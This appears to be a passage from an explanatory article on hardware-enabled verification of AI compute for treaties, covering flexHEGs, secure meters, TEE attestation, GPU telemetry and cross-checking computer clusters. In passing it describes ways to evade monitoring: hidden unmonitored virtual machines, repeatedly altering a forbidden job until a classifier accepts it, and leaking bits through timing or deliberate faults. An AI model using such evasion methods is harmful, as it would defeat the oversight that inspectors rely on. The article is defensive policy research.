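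Secure meters would release signed counts, which can reveal more than a verdict. O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge and consent. They don't know whether a monitor could classify a chip's work from performance counters or would have to inspect the program's memory. A monitor with more access is harder to deceive but can leak more. Their proposals came out of a workshop in August 2024 and still need research on how to stop resets and protect the path.

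### A sealed chip with its own auditor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use such a monitor to control the data going in and out of an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would check locally whether the chip's work met an agreed rule, then sign a certificate that the owner could show to others. The signing key would stay inside the enclosure, which would erase it if anyone tried to break in.

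Petrie and Aarne examine a rule that limits the total computing used to train a model. A simple running total doesn't work because chips pass data back and forth, so some operations get counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the correct total is 3,000.

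Each guarantee processor would instead keep a count for every chip that contributed to its data and attach the list of counts to anything it sends. The receiver would merge that list with its own, keeping the higher count wherever a chip appears in both. The sum of the counts would then be the correct total.

For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest including it in certificates so that someone can combine results later without counting any work twice. But an inspector could also learn from the list how many chips the developer used and how much work each one did. Petrie and colleagues say a flexHEG could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computing without giving the exact figure. To do both, guarantee processors would have to keep the list encrypted among themselves and tell the inspector only whether the total was below the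 limit.

The rules must be changeable because AI changes quickly, but a new rule could release more data. Petrie and Aarne would accept an update only if a set number of parties signed it, for example three of five. That protects an owner from a single hostile government, but three governments could still agree to expose a fourth's work. The owner could ask for a veto over any update that widens the output. Building permanent limits into the hardware would be safer still, but then nobody could repair a flaw in that part without the users' cooperation.

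The full system existed only as a design when its designers described it in April 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power at high resolution, the part closest to an inspector's sensor. They estimated that a programme costing $10 million to $100 million could have the system ready in two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing hardware. If chip makers had to build it into their designs, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI work.

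### Using the TEEs that already exist

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil already use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to run AI services whose operators aren't supposed to see users' data. The program running inside the TEE could also enforce safety rules and record how much computing each request used. An inspector would check the attestation and receive the agreed log entries without seeing the conversations.

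Companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify the keys behind each attestation, and anyone who can certify a false key can sign statements about a machine that doesn't exist. A state is unlikely to trust companies in a rival country with this power. TEE.fail showed that the keys aren't always safe from the machine's owner either. Gloria Z thinks the security flaws are fixable but considers the makers' control of the keys one of the hardest problems.

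An attestation also describes one virtual machine, not everything a data centre is doing. The operator could start a second virtual machine with no monitoring, and the first would have no way to detect it. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that capacity goes to hidden work, it reaches 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit in a draft treaty, after

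10²⁴ / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or about four months. External power sensors could help to expose the hidden work, so TEEs and physical measurements may be more useful together.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) cites Nvidia's exclusion of advanced physical and side-channel attacks as a reason to use a method that doesn't rely on a protected meter. The GPU performs known tasks, such as matrix multiplications, and the inspector infers how busy the GPU is from their timing and memory use. This method needs no secret key on the GPU and doesn't read the owner's model, but it takes up some of the GPU's time and reveals little about the type of work.

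| Design | Who controls the keys | What leaves | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARE-AI | Whoever approves the chip's firmware | A yes-or-no verdict, sometimes with a layer number | Software tests and estimates of chip area |
| Secure meters | Each chip makes its own; a registry lists them | Signed counts | Proposal; ordinary counters exist |
| FlexHEGs | Each sealed device holds its own; several parties approve updates | A signed certificate | Proposal with a power-measuring prototype |
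| Monitoring in a TEE | The hardware makers | An attestation and agreed log entries | In commercial use for private AI, not for treaties |

### The antenna outside

None of these designs reduces the GPU's electromagnetic emissions, so someone with an antenna can still record them without the inspector's device, as Xiao and colleagues did with ModelSpy. If outsiders can already do this at a given site, hiding the same signal from the inspector protects very little.

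Observation isolation is most useful at a site that already keeps outsiders away with distance, guards and shielding. An inspector's sensor is inside those barriers with the owner's permission, so limiting what it releases prevents leaks that the barriers don't stop. But the sensor's power and data connections have to pass through the shield. Sending the results over optical fibre would avoid creating a new path for electrical signals.

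### Asking the same question many times

A narrow answer, such as yes or no, protects a secret only if the inspector can't keep changing the question. Suppose a model has between 1 and 128 layers. An inspector who can ask "more than 64?", then "more than 32?" or "more than 96?", and so on, will find the exact number in seven answers. The two sides therefore have to agree on the test and how often the inspector can run it, as well as the form of the answer.

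Owners can also exploit repeated tests. Petrie and Aarne concede that an operator who doesn't mind getting caught could keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it. This is harder for an operator who wants to avoid detection, especially without knowing how the classifier works. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep those details secret from a state, and a treaty may require the parties to publish them.

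One proposal is to update the classifier periodically and rerun it on old records, so that a cheater would have to fool future versions as well as the current one. But the device must then keep those records, which gives a thief more to steal, and each new run can reveal more about the same data. Deleting the records after each verdict is safer for an honest owner, but it means a cheater has to fool the classifier only once.

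### Who would both sides trust to build it?

Governments have tried before to build their own access into other people's hardware. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls after showing they had the authority to do so. O'Gara and colleagues say it never caught on, partly because of privacy objections and technical weaknesses. They suggest publishing the design of any monitoring hardware so that owners can see what it does.

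Even if a chip's design is open, the factory may not have followed it. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using FPGAs, programmable chips whose regular structure may make tampering easier to spot. But Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers altered a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. The change added no circuit and is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

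Random scans also protect the inspector better than the owner. An owner who wants to hide a large training run has to tamper with many devices, so a modest sample would probably include one of them. A spy may need to alter only one device in the right place, and a sample will probably miss it.

The enclosure has a similar limitation. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. They argue that preventing an owner from tampering with many devices unnoticed is enough for checking past work. Seals and cameras might achieve that, but they don't help an owner whose data has already leaked.

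Another proposal is to put guarantee processors from three manufacturers in each device and accept any result that two of them agree on. One dishonest manufacturer then can't change the result. But all three processors see the private data, so it could leak from three places instead of one. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a single bad processor might be able to sabotage the AI chip.

### Separate computers that check each other

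Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build chips that two rival states both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The alternative is for each side to use its own hardware and restrict how the other's hardware communicates.

Cankaya's design places at least three small computer clusters inside the owner's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The owner, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers. They all receive the same evidence, analyse it separately and compare results, and nothing leaves unless they agree. The evidence is network traffic, but the same arrangement could handle power-sensor recordings.

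The result must still leave without hidden signals in its timing or in the light that carries it along the fibre. The owner's equipment therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and can send results in batches or at random times. Splitters in the fibre let the inspector's computer confirm that the owner has not changed the message. They can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. The two sides have to agree that a few such parts are sound, which is much easier than agreeing that a processor is sound.

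A dishonest cluster can still refuse to agree. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a one-bit leak and proposes a limit on how many faults the parties tolerate before they investigate. The limit must also account for timing. If the clusters released a verdict every five seconds and the inspector could see which verdict failed, a single fault in a day could occur at any of 17,280 moments and carry about 14 bits. Reporting only at the end of the day that a fault had occurred would reduce this to one bit.
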